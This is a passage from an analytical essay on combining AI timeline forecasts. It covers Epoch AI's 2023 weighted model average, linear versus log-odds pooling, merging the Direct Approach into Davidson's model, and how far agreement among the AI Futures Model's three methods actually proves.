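Most other forecasters were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions made over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own estimates of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 were too low.

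Delaying a model's dates out of caution would have made most forecasts worse over those 18 months. It might not over longer periods, since Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 was far too early. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates both earlier and later, and subtitled its April 2026 post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

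## Attempts to combine the models

Forecasters have combined timeline models in two ways. Some average the models' probabilities, which works for any set of forecasts. Others fit part of one model into another, which makes sense only if both parts measure the same thing.

### A weighted average from 2023

The best-documented average of the models is in Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI forecasts. Eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially correct. Epoch AI scaled each person's probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people. The review covers biological anchors but not the Direct Approach or any of the later compute-based models.

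| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Average weight | Range among staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

Davidson's earlier semi-informative priors model uses almost no information about how AI works. It treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. The simplest such rule, Laplace's rule of succession, puts that chance at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures. The phase transitions model is based on how often the world economy has moved to much faster growth, and the insights-based model is based on the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have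 already made. The last model estimates when scientists could simulate a whole human brain.

The weighted average gives a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050, a 54% chance by 2100 and a median of 2089. (Applying the weights to the table's figures gives 29% and 51%. The difference probably comes from the smooth curves that Epoch AI fitted to each model before averaging.) The median is 37 years later than that of Cotra's biological anchors model, which has half the total weight. By 2100 the other four models together contribute only about 12 percentage points, so the average can't pass 50% until biological anchors reaches roughly 76%.

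The combined forecast also depends heavily on who set the weights. The staff member who gave biological anchors the most weight, 0.83, would get about a 41% chance of arrival by 2050 and a median in the 2060s. The one who gave it the least, 0.14, would get 16% by 2050 and 33% by 2100.

Epoch AI separately averaged five forecasts based on personal or group judgement and got a median of 2045. It gave the largest weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, whose median was 2043. The forecasting website Metaculus got 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, Karnofsky's 0.12 and a 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08. All five medians fall between 2039 and 2060, so the choice of weights matters much less than it would for more widely spread forecasts.

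The 44-year gap between 2045 and 2089 therefore comes mostly from disagreement about whether to give much weight to models that ignore recent progress in AI. Epoch AI thought most of the judgement-based forecasters probably gave such models little weight. Averaging the two medians as if they were independent would count biological anchors twice, because Cotra's personal forecast started from her own model.

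### The averaging rule

Epoch AI used a different rule for each group. Take the 47% and 11% that biological anchors and semi-informative priors give for 2050, with equal weights. The linear average is

(47% + 11%) ÷ 2 = 29%

The other rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). Here the odds are 0.887 and 0.124. The square root of their product is 0.331, and turning that back into a probability gives

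0.331 ÷ 1.331 ≈ 25%

Epoch AI averaged the explicit models linearly because each starts from different assumptions. If exactly one of them is right, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by each model's chance of being right. But the staff's weights had to add up to 1, so they assigned no probability to every model being wrong. Cotra had reserved 10% for the possibility that all her own anchors were wrong.

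For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds, which is common practice for pooling the views of people who have each considered all the evidence they know. One advantage is that forecasters get the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after averaging. If they learn something that is twice as likely if AI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't, each forecaster's odds of arrival by 2050 double. The geometric mean of those odds also doubles, so a pooled probability of 25% becomes 40%.

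The linear average isn't consistent in this way if the weights stay fixed. Updating the two forecasts and then averaging them gives 42%, while updating the average of 29% gives 45%. The two results agree only if the forecaster also shifts the weight on biological anchors from 50% to 57%, because the evidence was more likely under that model. Anyone who uses Epoch AI's weights today would need to adjust them in the same way for evidence since 2023.

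The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes the geometric rule even for people's judgements. It considers two experts who give probabilities of 10% and 1%, when the person asking has no idea which one to trust. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, but the essay argues that the plain average, 5.5%, is a better answer. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the plain average follows from the same reasoning Epoch AI applied to models.

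Epoch AI warned that its combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of aggregation, but this isn't true of every number in the review. For 2050, using the geometric rule on all five models lowers the average only from 29% to 24%, whereas one staff member's weights give 41% and another's give 16%. For 2100, both rules give 51%.

The averaging method matters far more when one model nearly rules an event out. If a model gave 0.1% instead of 11%, the linear average with 47% would be 24%, but the geometric rule would give 3%. Averaging the median dates instead of the probabilities can also give very different results. The insights-based model has a median later than 3000, so moving 3% of the weight from biological anchors to the insights-based model would make the average date at least 28 years later.

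### Averages of different events

Even with the right weights and rule, an average of forecasts is hard to interpret when they concern different events, because it isn't the probability of any of them. Samotsvety forecast when an AI could pass as a top-5% human with access to experts, even if the judge is trying to expose it. The brain emulation model estimates when a technology will arrive that may never be needed for transformative AI. Cotra's date is when a training run becomes affordable.

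Averaging the models' forecasts makes sense only if they are forecasts of the same event. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance that AI can replace a company's researchers by the end of 2027, and another gives a 2% chance that it can do every physical and cognitive job by then. A forecaster could accept both numbers, because the second event is much harder to achieve. The average, 26%, would then be too low for the first event and too high for the second. To combine the models, a forecaster would first need to convert their forecasts to a shared milestone, which introduces errors of its own.

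Convergence Analysis compared timeline forecasts in 2024 but chose not to calculate a combined date. The comparison covered biological anchors (median 2052), the Direct Approach (median 2033), surveys, forecasting contests and the views of well-known individuals. The forecasts used different definitions, years and probabilities, so comparing them directly would have required a lot of extrapolation. The organisation still found it notable that most medians fell within 10 to 40 years, whereas some sceptics expected AI to take more than a century.

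But it also gave reasons to doubt that the similarity was strong evidence. People who publish forecasts read other forecasts, so a new one may partly repeat an old one. Any average also depends on which forecasts are included. An early list leaned towards short timelines, so the researcher added sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson, and acknowledged that the entries didn't all deserve the same weight.

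### Fitting one model's requirement into another

Compute-based models are easy to split into parts because they estimate the compute required largely separately from the compute supplied. GATE, for example, is an economic growth model built around a compute requirement from biological anchors. When Barnett introduced the Direct Approach in 2023, he suggested putting its requirement into Davidson's model, which would add the feedback his own model lacked, but he hadn't done so himself.

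A commenter on his post tried a quick version. Barnett's central range was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and Davidson's online model also uses 2022 as its base year, so the numbers needed no conversion. Entering the two ends of the range into Davidson's model gave full automation between 2029 and 2044. The commenter then doubled Davidson's figure for how much software improves with each doubling of research, to match past data better, and the range narrowed to 2027–2033. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about three years in the first version and a little over one year in the second.

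Nobody seems to have published a model that runs the Direct Approach's whole distribution through Davidson's simulation. The closest is Crox's 2025 rerun, whose compute requirement is only twice Barnett's central estimate. With measured growth, it gives a date of late 2028, which is probably close to what such a model would have produced.

A proper merger would have to solve two problems that the quick version avoids. First, the Direct Approach gives a single compute requirement, for a model that can write like a scientist, while Davidson's simulation needs a requirement for each share of tasks that AI could automate. Second, Barnett said his method was really about when language models could reason reliably over long stretches of text. He thought it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow, and hoped a takeoff model could help explore that step.

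The Direct Approach could supply the missing thresholds if shorter texts stood for easier tasks. In its formula, compute rises with the 6.5th power of the length of text over which a model must pass as human, so a text four times as long needs about 8,000 times the compute. A forecaster could therefore get close to Davidson's effective FLOP gap of 10,000, without using evidence about brains, by assuming that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks once it passed as human for one scientific paper and all of them once it did so for four. But the link between text length and a share of the economy would be a guess.

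The other problem is double counting. The Direct Approach's distribution and Davidson's simulations both already account for the fact that existing models aren't transformative. A forecaster who put one into the other would use much the same evidence twice and get a date that is too late.

### Three anchors in one model

The AI Futures Model now combines several requirements in a single simulation. The group had considered other methods, including biological anchors, when it released the model in December 2025, but ran out of time. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues ran the model separately with requirements based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, then merged the results in a weighted mixture, with each author choosing their own weights. The mixture averages probabilities linearly, so it treats the three methods as competing alternatives, as Epoch AI had treated its models.

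The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would correspond to, and because uplift's growth is closer to a steady exponential in effective compute. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability, and its inputs also need judgement. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold as their central estimate of the current rate.

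### How much the agreement proves

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date, although reasonable inputs to the simple uplift rule can put an Automated Coder anywhere from September 2027 to spring 2030, a range of about 30 months. If three methods gave independent dates spread evenly over that range, all three would fall within three months of one another less than 3% of the time. So the agreement probably isn't due to chance. Either each method estimates the true date quite accurately, or something links their inputs.

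The most obvious link is Kokotajlo, who chose both the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and the growth rate for uplift. He had cut the time horizon from three years to one in April. Someone who believes automated coding is one or two years away could make both choices sensibly and still be guided by that belief, even without calculating a date.

The differences between the forecasters support the same conclusion. Although the forecasters used the same program and three methods, their medians were up to 26 months apart. Those dates include small personal adjustments, but the gap is much larger than the difference between the medians Kokotajlo got from the three methods. A better test would have one forecaster set the inputs for time horizons, another for uplift and a third for revenue, without seeing one another's results.

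The methods also share one simulation of how effective compute grows. An error in today's growth rate would mostly cancel out, because the program converts each trend from calendar time into effective compute and back. For example, nine doublings of four months each take three years at any constant growth rate. An error in the forecast of how that rate will change does not cancel out.

If the three methods put an Automated Coder 14, 15 and 16 months away, but growth turns out to be 1.7 times as fast as the simulation assumed, the correct dates would be about 8, 9 and 9 months away. The methods would still agree with one another, but all three would be more than five months too late. Something like this may have happened, since Lifland and colleagues inferred in November that the speedup from AI was 1.7-fold.

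Models built separately by different people should provide a better check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It was a response to the larger model's complexity, which can make a forecast more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. The paper also argues that the larger model's dates depend too strongly on the time-horizon trend, and suggests that rough estimates of uplift would give a much narrower range. The AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred method six months later.

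When METR published the simpler model in February 2026, its date of 2032 was close to Lifland's forecast and later than Kokotajlo's. The match with Lifland's wasn't exact, because METR's date was for the automation of nearly all AI research, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. Both dates now look late compared with the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

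For that forecast, Lifland and colleagues used the filtered runs of the AI Futures Model to judge which inputs were plausible for their simple extrapolation of research taste. This combines parts of two models, but it makes the models' results less independent.

Most forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, so averaging more of them wouldn't have fixed the error. A cruder correction would have worked better over the 18 months that Todd scored. Taking what AI company leaders expected within six months, and allowing six to 18 months for it, would have been fairly accurate.
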